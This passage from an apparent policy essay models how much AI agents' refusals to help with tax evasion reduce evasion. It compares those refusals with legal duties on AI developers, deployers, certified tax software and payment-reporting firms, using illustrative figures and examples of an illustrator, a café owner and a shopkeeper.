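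Whether partial coverage is enough depends on how the authority finds evaders. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a population of 50 million filers, the work is too hard to do by hand, and evasion spreads only above a tipping point of 11 per cent, as in the earlier model with cheap evasion. The 4.4 million requests that still succeed amount to 8.8 per cent of filers, so evasion should decline. If half of those refused switched, instead of 30 per cent, 6 million requests would succeed, or 12 per cent, and evasion would spread. If the authority checks returns roughly at random, there is no tipping point. Each case prevented then saves $600 whatever other filers do, so refusal is worthwhile even though it never solves the whole problem.

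### Duties on other firms

Legislators can also put duties on firms, and users find these duties harder to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. A duty on developers is the easiest to apply, because there are few of them, but it does little about a model that anyone can already download and alter. A duty on deployers reaches further, because most people who want a permissive agent will go to a website that runs one for them, and the state can find and penalise the company behind the website. If three-quarters of the 4.4 million successful requests went through such companies, a duty on deployers could reach 3.3 million of them, although some users would switch again.

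O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that government agents should refuse to deal with agents that can't prove they follow the law. A tax authority could do something similar by accepting returns only from certified software. That might keep out agents built for evasion, but it wouldn't reveal the illustrator's $2,400, because a return that omits a payment looks the same whichever software sends it. She could also complete the form herself, with advice from an agent that the authority never sees.

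Payment firms can see the income that agents refuse to help hide. Suppose they had to report 70 per cent of the payments behind the 10 million requests, and a tenth of the people affected switched to cash. If everyone else affected declared the income, the reporting duty would prevent 6.3 million cases of evasion, more than the agents' refusals did. Agents that refused as often as before would prevent about 2.1 million of the remaining 3.7 million, bringing the total to about 8.4 million.

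A reporting duty on payment firms would work better than refusal against the illustrator, who can leave out a payment without help. It would also face the privacy objection that defeated the 2021 proposal for bank reports. Refusal works better against the café owner, because payment firms can't report his cash sales and false records take real work to produce. The shopkeeper's bank already does the reporting, and an agent that warns him about the law adds most of what is missing.
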